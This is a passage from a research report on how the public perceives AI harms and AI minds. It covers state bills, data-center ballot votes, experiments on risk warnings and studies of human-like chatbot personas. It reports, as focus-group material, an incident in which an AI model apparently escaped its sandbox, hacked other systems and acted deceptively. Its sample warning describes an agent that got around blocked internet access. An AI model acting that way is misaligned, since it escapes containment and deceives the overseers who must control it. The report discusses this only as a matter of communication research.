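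Small differences at each step compound into a large difference in attention. If a chatbot's harms have an 80% chance of passing each of the six steps, about 26% will reach the database (0.8⁶). If a credit program's harms have a 40% chance at each step, only about 0.4% will (0.4⁶). The chatbot's harms are 64 times as likely to appear, although they are only twice as likely to pass any single step. Perceived mind could raise the chance of passing some steps, for example by making it obvious that AI was involved. A famous company or a victim who speaks to reporters could also raise it.

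Counting the news reports attached to each incident in the AI Incident Database doesn't work as a measure of attention. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) explain in *From Incidents to Insights* that a single enthusiastic contributor often submits many of the reports on an incident, so the count partly measures that person's effort.

Deepfake fraud offers a fairer comparison in one respect, because the same legislature considered it alongside a bill about AI minds. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or voice recording made with AI, which a criminal can use to impersonate somebody. According to Ungovr, an unofficial tracker of AI laws, the Ohio Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would make it a crime to use deepfakes for identity fraud. A bill to declare AI nonsentient, introduced in 2025, was still in committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' official record, *House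 Bill 469*.

This evidence comes from two bills in one state, and the bills started in different chambers. Statehouse News Bureau's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn* (2026) reported that Ohio had dozens of AI bills and that several had stalled, so it was not unusual for a bill to get stuck in committee.

### Which harms the news covers

Allaham and colleagues studied news coverage of AI in general rather than comparing famous episodes. They collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. They used a language model to identify 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could count in more than one category.

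| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, emotional harm, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, toxic or violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
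| Environmental | Energy, water, mining | 1.9% |

Economic risks such as job losses appeared in about 25% of the articles, and deception and manipulation in 18.5%. Discrimination, a typical harm of software that makes decisions in the background, appeared in 13%, nearly twice the share for all existential risks. Even existential risks do not require an AI that seems to have feelings.

These figures make it unlikely that journalists write mainly about machines with minds and ignore ordinary harm. However, Allaham and colleagues left out articles that reported no negative effects, so they could have excluded an article about whether LaMDA was sentient. They also counted a front-page story the same as a short item that few people read. The model they used to sort effects put about 15% of 1,060 hand-sorted effects into an irrelevant category.

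### Bills that deny AI a mind

Some legislators have responded directly to the idea of AI minds. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that legislatures in at least nine American states had introduced or enacted laws denying that AI can have consciousness, legal personhood (the ability to hold rights and duties, as a company does) or moral status. Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2.

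Ohio's H.B. 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from marrying, owning property or running a company (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). It would also require developers to prioritize safety.

The sponsors of bills to deny AI personhood do not seem to be afraid of AI minds. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* quotes Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma bill's sponsor, who said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Maynard was worried about people trying to marry AI companions and about confusion over whether AI is sentient. A Kentucky proposal addresses a more practical hazard, that people will blame AI to avoid criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

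Opponents of AI personhood can also worry about losing control of AI while doubting that it has a mind. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious and include loss of control among the problems with giving AI legal personhood.

The timing suggests that laws denying AI personhood were not simply a response to media attention. Idaho passed its law in the 2022 regular session, which ended in March, before Lemoine's claim became public. Utah's law denies personhood to plants, animals and bodies of water as well as AI, so its supporters probably had broader concerns than chatbots.

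Personhood bills are also a small part of AI legislation. LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026) counted more than 150 AI bills in 19 states by mid-January. Oklahoma's bill and one from each of the five states where The Regulatory Review found personhood bills pending in June would make six, at most 4% of that total. Such totals depend heavily on how an AI bill is defined. LexisNexis found five in Ohio a month before the Statehouse News Bureau reported dozens.

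A vote of 94 to 2 may have more to do with the cost of a bill than with how much anyone cares about the issue. Declaring a chatbot nonsentient costs taxpayers little and probably costs companies nothing. Rules that would change a product are more likely to meet organized resistance. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies have tried to write exemptions for some of their key products into state chatbot safety rules. Legislators have passed chatbot laws anyway. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) lists three new laws from one week in spring, two on chatbots in Oregon and Idaho and one on health care in Tennessee.

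### Laws about the most powerful AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of these developers starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so.

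According to Mengesha and colleagues, the California and New York reporting rules cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. None of these depends on whether an AI seems to feel. Loss of control is closely connected with agency, which fits the results of the Corion experiments. But a legislator could also support the rules because AI that escapes human control could do great damage, whatever kind of mind it seems to have.

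The rules would not require anyone to report a welfare program that wrongly stopped payments to thousands of families. Legislators may overlook harm that draws little attention, or they may simply have chosen to regulate a few companies whose products could cause a catastrophe. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including systems that help decide who qualifies for public benefits. Mengesha and colleagues think its definition of "serious" still leaves out many harms.

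In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Because superintelligence is a matter of ability, the bill is better evidence of concern about capability or agency than about machines that feel.

The dates of laws are a poor guide to when people became afraid. Legislators worked on New York's RAISE Act for months before the governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect more than a year after that. A researcher who compared 2027 polls with the laws that took effect that year could easily link the laws to the wrong events.

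### Data centers on the ballot

American voters acted most directly on AI in November 2026, when they voted on local measures to restrict construction of data centers, the large facilities full of computers that run AI and other online services. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of the 41, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Its only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota.

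Ohio had 21 of the data center measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four towns there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five others approved outright bans. Such rules would apply to all AI alike, whether a data center runs a talkative chatbot or loan software.

The reasons people gave were mostly about harm to their own communities. Trapnell mentions electricity, water, land and noise. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds a desire for local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, quotes Jamil Davis, who went door to door in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter. Davis said people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time. Mahoney also describes worries about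 air pollution and about companies that build in Black neighborhoods without giving residents a say.

These votes are some of the best evidence against the attention version of the claim. Citizens introduced more than half of the measures, so many residents had noticed the problem and organized without waiting for a politician to raise it. News coverage also seems to have been unnecessary at first. Environmental harm appeared in fewer than 2% of the articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, which ran up to October 2024. Coverage may have grown a great deal since then, but people can see from their own bills that they are paying more for electricity.

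The results do not measure national opinion. Citizens are more likely to put a measure on the ballot where opposition is already strong, which would make 40 wins out of 41 less surprising. But opposition was also common elsewhere in Ohio. In a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

Some people may also have voted against data centers because they dislike or fear AI itself. Unlike chatbots or superintelligence, a data center in their own town was something they could vote to stop. Researchers could measure how much this matters by asking residents about two proposed buildings, an AI data center and a factory, that make the same noise and need the same amount of water and power. If the data center met more opposition, fear or dislike of AI would be a likely reason. Asking the same residents how much mind they see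 in AI would show whether perceived mind was related to their opposition.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Data centers were also an issue in national campaigns. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Ohio, made them central to his campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers". In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes candidates of both parties campaigning on utility bills, job losses and children's use of chatbots.

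Concern about utility bills and job losses has little to do with perceived mind. Children's use of chatbots is more like the case of loneliness. A child may confide in a chatbot that seems to understand, and parents may worry about the effects even if they see it as a mindless product.

Campaign topics show what candidates expected voters to care about, which may differ from what decided how people voted. Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. AI may still get more attention from the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Stanciuc quotes Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, who joked that technology executives would have to "plant new forests" to supply paper for all the subpoenas.

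## Experiments on how to warn people about AI

A public warning about AI that features a machine scheming against its makers may gain attention, but readers could conclude that software that doesn't scheme is safe. An accurate account of a program that wrongly stops welfare payments would not mislead readers but might attract few of them.

Researchers and campaigners have recently tested several kinds of warning. Most tests varied which danger people heard about, not how much mind the AI seemed to have, so they are more informative about warnings in general than about warnings of scheming machines.

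### Sandman's formula

In the mid-1980s, the American consultant Peter Sandman coined the formula "risk = hazard + outrage". In *Fending off outrage* (2018), from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, he explains that hazard is how dangerous a risk is and outrage is how upsetting it is. Outrage includes anger as well as fear.

Sandman estimates that the correlation between hazard and outrage is only about 0.2, according to PRNEWS's *Risk Communication Formula*. Squaring this gives 0.04, so differences in hazard would account for about 4% of the variation in outrage.

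His advice depends on how high each one is. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Hazard | Outrage | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Alert people ("precaution advocacy") | A program wrongly stops welfare payments and few people know |
| Low | High | Calm people ("outrage management") | A harmless chatbot says it dreads being shut down |
| High | High | Help people cope ("crisis communication") | Criminals use AI to shut down a city's hospitals |
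| Medium | Medium | Discuss the risk | A school considers using an AI tutor |

When outrage is too low, the communicator tries to raise it enough for people to take precautions or demand them. When it is too high, telling people to calm down does not help. *Outrage Management* quotes Sandman's alternatives, including apologizing for mistakes, acknowledging grievances and crediting others for improvements. The chatbot's developer might apologize for releasing a product that talked this way and thank the users who complained. A BCcampus textbook warns that addressing the hazard while ignoring the outrage will probably make matters worse, so publishing only a safety record could backfire.

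The formula is a rule of thumb. According to AIHA (2024), Sandman used a plus sign because he thought lay readers would find addition easier to understand. The formula does not specify whether perceived mind causes outrage.

A bigger difficulty is that someone must estimate the hazard before choosing a task. People who think AI could escape human control see a high hazard that the public takes too lightly, while skeptics see a low hazard that the public takes too seriously. By the same formula, the first group should raise the alarm and the second should calm people down. A company can also misuse the formula by treating justified complaints as excess outrage.

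### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

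In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated outcomes including existential risks and immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Depending on the experiment, they rated whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

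The existential headlines made existential risks seem more plausible. On a five-point scale, people who read them rated AI's capability to cause such risks 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment, and 0.25 points higher in the third. The next table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. If the headlines distracted people from those harms, the effects should be negative.

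| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
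| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only clearly significant one. Reading about extinction may have made people think AI was more capable of harm in general.

The exception is the drop in perceived impact in the second experiment. Its p-value was below 0.01 before Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing several hypotheses, and just above the usual 0.05 threshold afterwards. They did not find a drop in the larger third experiment. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect on this one rating is still possible. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi more cautiously call no consistent evidence of distraction.

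In the third experiment, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This was true even of those who had just read about existential threats.

### Attention as a fixed budget

These results count against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that worrying more about extinction must mean worrying less about bias. They are less relevant to Agar and Vilaça's concern that worry about superintelligence could displace worry about climate change, because the main results cover only AI.

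A rating scale also lets participants avoid choosing between risks. They can give ten out of ten to both extinction and bias, but a legislative committee with 20 days for hearings has to divide those days among topics. If it spends five more days on superintelligence, it has five fewer for everything else, even if voters are just as worried about the other topics as before. A foundation has to divide its grant money in the same way.

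Freire and colleagues agree that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. They cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Showing that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms would take several steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version of the distraction argument, in which this talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. It questions the first step because ChatGPT could have caused the investment, which then led to more talk of extinction. It questions the second because companies with more money may still care about present harms, which can damage their brands.

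The experiments did not isolate the effect of perceived mind either. Stories about AI escaping human control differ from stories about biased software in how much agency the AI seems to have, but also in how severe, distant and speculative the danger is.

### Which messages people say would move them

A warning can change people's ratings without making them do anything. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

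Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each of the 18 messages 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 / 18). This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. The theme generally mattered more than the way a message presented it, although one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

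The ranking is relative, so a message could finish last and still persuade many people. If a message about jobs would persuade 25% of readers to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 20%, the extinction message could rank last. The test also didn't measure whether anybody acted. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but seldom connected their own job worries with politics, often thinking it was up to them to retrain.

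Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk did badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of an AI takeover. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that these explanations apply to AI. Whatever the reason, the result does not fit the suspicion that a powerful machine with plans of its own alarms people most.

### Persuading and informing

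Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public to demand regulation, including rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Their test suits that aim, but a message that mobilizes people may not give them an accurate idea of the danger.

Suppose that a product seriously harms 2 in 1,000 users, and that people initially guess 1 in 1,000. A vivid story raises the average guess to 50 in 1,000 and persuades 30% of readers to sign a petition. A plain account raises it to 3 in 1,000 and persuades 10%. Researchers who counted only signatures would choose the story, even though its readers overestimate the harm by a factor of 25.

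The paper comes close to making this trade-off openly. It discusses the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, which led to a lawsuit and wide coverage of AI's role. It explains that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so such a story may make these deaths seem more common than they are. But it still describes vivid stories of real harm as useful for raising concern, "regardless of how common they may be".

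Campaigners can inform people with a true story if they also say how common the harm is. For example, they could describe one family's loss and then give the best estimate of how many other families have suffered the same harm, or admit that nobody knows.

### Naming a company or a real incident

Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a study of British attitudes to AI, tested five recorded policy messages in a December 2025 survey. Listeners turned a dial between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each message as it played, then rated it again afterwards.

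After listening, people rated a message about copyright highest (75.4). The message accused technology companies led by American billionaires of taking creative work, and called for consent and payment. Support rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds around a line that called this robbery. A message about innovation, which named no company or harm, scored lowest (67.1). A message about keeping AI under human control in the long term had the weakest response while playing, although many listeners found it more persuasive on reflection.

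Diffusion concludes that messages work best when they name a responsible actor, a concrete harm and a remedy. That is plausible, but the five messages also covered different topics, and British listeners may care more about artists than about innovation policy. The dial readings are also hard to interpret. When a message about workers accused global corporations of replacing British staff, two groups of listeners turned their dials below 50. Diffusion takes this as disapproval of the corporations, but the listeners could have been disapproving of the message. Playing the same message with and without the company's name would be a better test.

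A real event may also be more convincing than a prominent person's warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of American focus groups in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

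The second script replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them.

This is some of the best evidence that an AI with apparent agency can make a warning more effective. But the incident also proved that an AI could break out and attack others, so the participants may have been responding to evidence of hazard. The focus groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script too, such as by acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners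 may not need to describe a frightening AI to win support for regulation.

### Giving people a number

The closest test of a warning that included a number was about an undramatic hazard. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, studied parents of teenagers. In the main experiment, all 993 parents read that AI improves writing and language performance while students are using it. About half also read that high school students with access to GPT later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it, possibly because they had relied on AI instead of thinking for themselves.

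The researchers then asked all the parents to estimate the result of a different study, on critical thinking, and offered a bonus for close estimates. The warning lowered the estimates by 0.43 standard deviations. On average, parents who read it went from thinking AI helped students' skills to thinking it harmed them.

But the warning had no detectable effect on how much parents would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their own child. They offered over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. The warning did increase the share of parents who would prefer that no student use AI, from 44% to 57%. Parents apparently worried that their own child would fall behind if they alone refused.

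In a later experiment, a stronger warning that also summarized a policy report did reduce what parents would pay, but they still offered more when more teenagers used AI.

People can therefore respond to a hazard that involves no scheming or feelings. The study does not show that the number caused this response, because parents who saw it also read the explanation. The 20% was also the size of a harm, not its probability. A test of probabilities would give everyone the same description of a danger and vary only whether it affects 1 in 100 people or 1 in 10,000.

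### Explaining how AI goes wrong

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested explanations separately. They divided 500 American adults into five groups. One saw only the short disclaimer in the paper's title, beneath sample conversations about health. The other four also read cards describing individual risks, each with an example of a bad answer. These risks were either general or specific to health. For some groups, extra cards explained the causes, such as how language models generate text from probabilities.

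Trust in AI for health information averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the disclaimer (d = −0.45). Health-specific cards reduced trust more than general ones did (d = −0.26). Adding the causes may have reduced trust slightly further (d = −0.21), but this result was not statistically significant.

Scores also fell on the part of the trust scale that measured whether people saw AI as honest and interested in the user's well-being. A plain description of bad answers can evidently make an AI seem less trustworthy without portraying it as an enemy.

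The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI, except for those who already knew more about language models. Many participants wrote that they would be careful or check important information, but few said how. The cards also had no detectable effect on people's preference for AI over a search engine when they wanted emotional companionship.

Examples can also mislead. One participant thought a card about privacy showed an AI retrieving a real person's medical records. Warnings need to be tested to see what readers conclude from them, including what the writer did not intend.

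### Fatigue and false reassurance

Sandman's advice to raise outrage when it is too low could fail if people stop listening after repeated alarms. There is little good evidence on whether this has happened with AI. A forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though warnings increased. It attributes the figures to the Seismic Foundation. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, two of whose authors work at Seismic, cites the foundation's research among polls showing steady concern of around 60%. Even if concern did fall, that would not show that warnings caused it, since people may have become used to AI by using it.

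The experiments, including Hou and colleagues' test of articles about danger, cannot show whether people start to ignore repeated warnings, because participants saw the warnings in a single session. Researchers could test this by sending people a warning every week for several months and measuring when they stop reading or responding.

Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certification made people trust an AI more before they used it, but also made them less vigilant. For instance, a label that certifies privacy might lead someone to assume that the AI's answers are accurate. Zhou and colleagues did not include a group without a warning, so it is unclear whether a line such as "AI can make mistakes" has any effect of its own.

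### What to put in a warning

The evidence supports some practical advice, but not all of it equally well.

| Advice | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State what the system can do, with a real example | A real incident convinced focus groups more than executives' warnings did | Weakly tested |
| State whom it could harm | Health-specific risks reduced trust more than general ones | Tested for trust, not accuracy |
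| State how likely the harm is | A warning with a figure changed parents' beliefs | Tested only together with an explanation |
| State who controls the system | Messages that named a responsible actor tended to score higher | Suggestive, because the topics also differed |
| Mention motives only where they change the hazard | Describing an AI as sentient greatly raised perceived mind but did not reliably raise perceived harm | Inference |

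This advice would be useful even if it didn't make warnings more persuasive. People can complain to the right place if they know who controls a system, and they can decide whether a precaution is worth the trouble if they know how likely the harm is. Where experts disagree about the likelihood, a warning can include the range of estimates and their sources.

A warning about the welfare program might read: "Last year, the welfare office's software wrongly stopped payments to 4,000 of the 200,000 families it checked. Appeals take six weeks. The office can suspend the software at any time." Adding that the program "targets" poor families would suggest an intention it does not have. If Ames and Fiske's results carry over to software, that wording would also make the same damage seem worse.

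Goals matter more in a warning about an AI agent, because they can make the agent harder to contain. The writer can describe those goals through behavior, as in "When testers blocked its internet access, the system found another connection." Whether the system felt trapped would matter to someone concerned about its welfare, but would not help anyone judge whether the next barrier will contain it.

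## Human-like personas and what they do to trust and caution

Users form an impression of an AI product's mind partly from its persona, meaning the name, voice, manner and self-description its developer gave it. Developers usually hope that a human-like persona will win people's trust. If it does, perceiving a mind makes people less careful with AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear followed perceived mind.

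Trust and fear are not exact opposites, since someone can distrust a chatbot's arithmetic without being afraid of it. Most experiments on personas measure how much people rely on a machine or how risky they find its advice, so they are more informative about caution than about fear.

### Trust in a machine's abilities

In an early experiment, reported in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, and a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed. A third group had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. Iris spoke much the same script that the experimenter read to the second group.

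People thought Iris had more of a mind than the nameless self-driving car (d = 0.65) and trusted it more overall (d = 0.48). The trust score combined answers to eight questions with two measures of how people reacted to a simulated crash, in which another car pulled out and hit theirs: their heart rate and how startled they looked on video. People riding with Iris reacted more calmly to the crash (d = 0.68), but their answers to the trust questions alone did not differ significantly from those of people in the nameless car.

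Staying calm in a crash is close to being less afraid, so this is some of the most direct evidence that a persona can reduce fear. But each group had only about 33 people, and Iris's name, gender and voice were introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown. The questions about Iris's mind were also mostly about ability, such as how smart the car was and how well it could plan a route, and people would naturally trust a car more if they thought it was good at these things.

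Waytz and colleagues expected some machines to seem more dangerous if they appeared to have a mind. They thought a military robot that appears able to think and plan should seem more lethal and sinister, because people will expect it to be better at killing. This could help explain why autonomy made AI seem more harmful in the Corion experiments, although a car that seemed to have a mind put people at ease.

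Trust may also affect whom people blame. Participants held Iris and its makers less responsible for the crash than the nameless car and its makers (d = 0.44). This leniency was reasonable because the other driver had caused the crash. The experiment did not test whether people are equally lenient when the car is at fault. If they are, friendly products would attract fewer complaints than their safety records warrant.

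Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, used two games to separate agency from experience. In the trust game, a player sends some money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. A player who starts with $10 and sends $6 ends up with $13 if the partner returns half of the $18, but only $4 if the partner keeps it all. In the dictator game, the player can give money away and gets nothing back, so the gift measures generosity.

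In one experiment, 150 people played a trust game and a dictator game with robots. The robots' descriptions differed on whether the robot could feel pain and whether it could plan and exercise self-control. In the trust game, people sent more to robots described as able to plan, whether or not the robots could also feel. They gave more in the dictator game to robots described as able to feel, regardless of whether those robots could plan.

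This result seems to conflict with the Corion experiments, perhaps because the two involved different kinds of agency. Corion's autonomy included losing interest in its work, whereas these robots had self-control, and Oudah and colleagues introduced them as programmed to interact socially with humans. People may welcome agency when they expect a machine to use it on their behalf and worry when it might pursue other goals. An experiment that described both kinds of agency could test this.

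### Who takes a chatbot's advice

People who think a chatbot is intelligent tend to follow its advice, but those who think it is conscious do not. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After answering each question, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. They also rated ChatGPT's consciousness and 20 other mental capacities.

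Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched to its answer more often. Among people who saw little feeling in it, those who rated its intelligence 25 points higher on the 100-point scale switched about 8 percentage points more often. People who attributed more feelings to ChatGPT took its advice slightly less often. Consciousness ratings had a correlation of −0.10 with taking advice, and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive relationship.

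However, people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). They expressed more trust than they showed in their behavior, the opposite of Iris's passengers. A questionnaire alone could therefore mislead a company checking whether a persona made its customers careless.

Relying on ChatGPT because it seemed intelligent did not help participants. The advice attributed to ChatGPT came from earlier participants and was right 62.5% of the time, while current participants' first answers were right 62.7% of the time. Each question had two options, so when the advice differed from a participant's answer, one of them was right. Because they were about equally accurate, each was right in about half of the disagreements, and switching to the advice made no difference to accuracy on average. Switching would have made answers worse if the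 advice had been less accurate.

These findings are correlational and concern factual questions. Colombatto and colleagues note that perceived emotions may matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health.

### A counselor that talks about its own pain

The effect of an AI claiming to feel can depend on what the AI looks like. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) had 193 Korean students hold a scripted conversation with an AI counselor called Cure. Its picture was either a photograph of a woman or an image of a faceless device. Depending on the group, Cure gave only factual information, recounted a painful experience someone else had told it about, or described the same experience as its own. In a separate check with 41 adults, Cure seemed least capable of feeling when it gave only facts and most capable when it described the experience as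 its own.

The table shows how close participants felt to Cure, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Cure's picture | Facts only | Someone else's pain | Its own pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faceless device | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

Trust in Cure's counseling ability followed a similar pattern. With the woman's photograph, trust rose from 3.19 when Cure gave only facts to 4.26 when Cure described its own pain. With the device, it was highest (4.37) when Cure talked about someone else's pain and lowest (3.60) when Cure talked about its own, but those differences could be due to chance.

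Jang and colleagues think a machine that talks about its own pain violates people's expectations of machines, much as Gray and Wegner argued about robots that seem to feel. Jang's team did not measure unease, so this explanation is tentative. They also excluded 21 people from the group that saw the device and heard about someone else's pain, because many of that group's responses arrived in a short period and looked unusual. The exclusion may have been right, but it affected the group whose high scores create the peak in the table. Another team should repeat the experiment before designers rely on the result.

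If the pattern is real, a photograph can change how competent an AI counselor seems without changing its advice. Jang and colleagues warn that a human face may also make a system's claims to have feelings believable when it has none.

### How risky a human-like adviser seems

Trust in an adviser and the perceived risk of its advice can rise together. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight versions of the chatbot, which differed in picture (a human photograph or a computer), name (David or "bot#156") and writing style (friendly or machine-like). They then rated how human-like the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky its recommendation was.

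People found the most human-like version of the chatbot somewhat more human than the most machine-like one (d = 0.35). However, neither trust in its competence nor trust in its goodwill differed significantly across the eight versions.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. Each additional point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.218 points more trust in the chatbot's competence. The most human-like version scored 0.57 points higher on human-likeness than the most machine-like one. If the relationship were causal, trust would therefore be 0.57 × 0.218 = 0.12 points higher for the most human-like version, or about 0.14 standard deviations. With about 157 people in each group, the experiment would usually miss an effect that small.

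People who found the chatbot more human-like thought its advice slightly riskier overall, although the paper's abstract emphasizes the reduction in perceived risk through trust. These findings are correlations, and they combine two opposite tendencies. Each point of human-likeness went with 0.218 points more trust in the chatbot's competence, and each point of trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk, so the reduction through trust was 0.218 × 0.320 = 0.070 points. But among people who trusted the chatbot equally, each point of human-likeness went with 0.154 points more perceived risk. Overall, each point of human-likeness therefore went with 0.154 − 0.070 = 0.084 points more perceived risk on a seven-point scale.

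Which tendency was stronger depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Among those who said they knew little, human-likeness went with lower perceived risk through trust, and the opposing tendency toward higher perceived risk was too weak to detect. Among those who said they knew a lot, the opposing tendency was clearly stronger. Reani and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people may take a friendly tone as a sign that the chatbot is selling something. If so, a human-like persona is most likely to reduce caution in people who are least able to recognize bad advice.

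### Too much caution and too little

A persona can make people misjudge a product even when it reveals nothing about the product's hazard. Suppose two health chatbots each give 50 wrong answers in 1,000. Users check 40% of the answers from the one that writes in a cold, technical style, but only 20% from the one that sounds warm. If checking a wrong answer always reveals the mistake, users miss 30 of the cold chatbot's mistakes and 40 of the warm one's, which is a third more.

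Too much caution can also do harm. A program with no name or voice might correctly warn a patient that two medicines are dangerous together, and the patient might ignore the warning because the program seems crude. Waytz and colleagues similarly argue that a safer car does no good if nobody is willing to use it.

In the equation fear = a + b(mind) + c(hazard), b would be negative for these products. Suppose that a is zero, b is −0.2 and c is 0.5, and that two products each have one unit of hazard. If the first seems to have one unit more mind than average and the second one unit less, fear is 0.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second. People would then fear the second product more than twice as much, even though the two are equally hazardous.

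The evidence does not show that warmth always has this effect. Intelligence and planning increased trust more consistently than feelings did, and the financial chatbot's friendly style did not noticeably affect trust. A product that seems warm but not very competent could make people more careful.

### Companion chatbots

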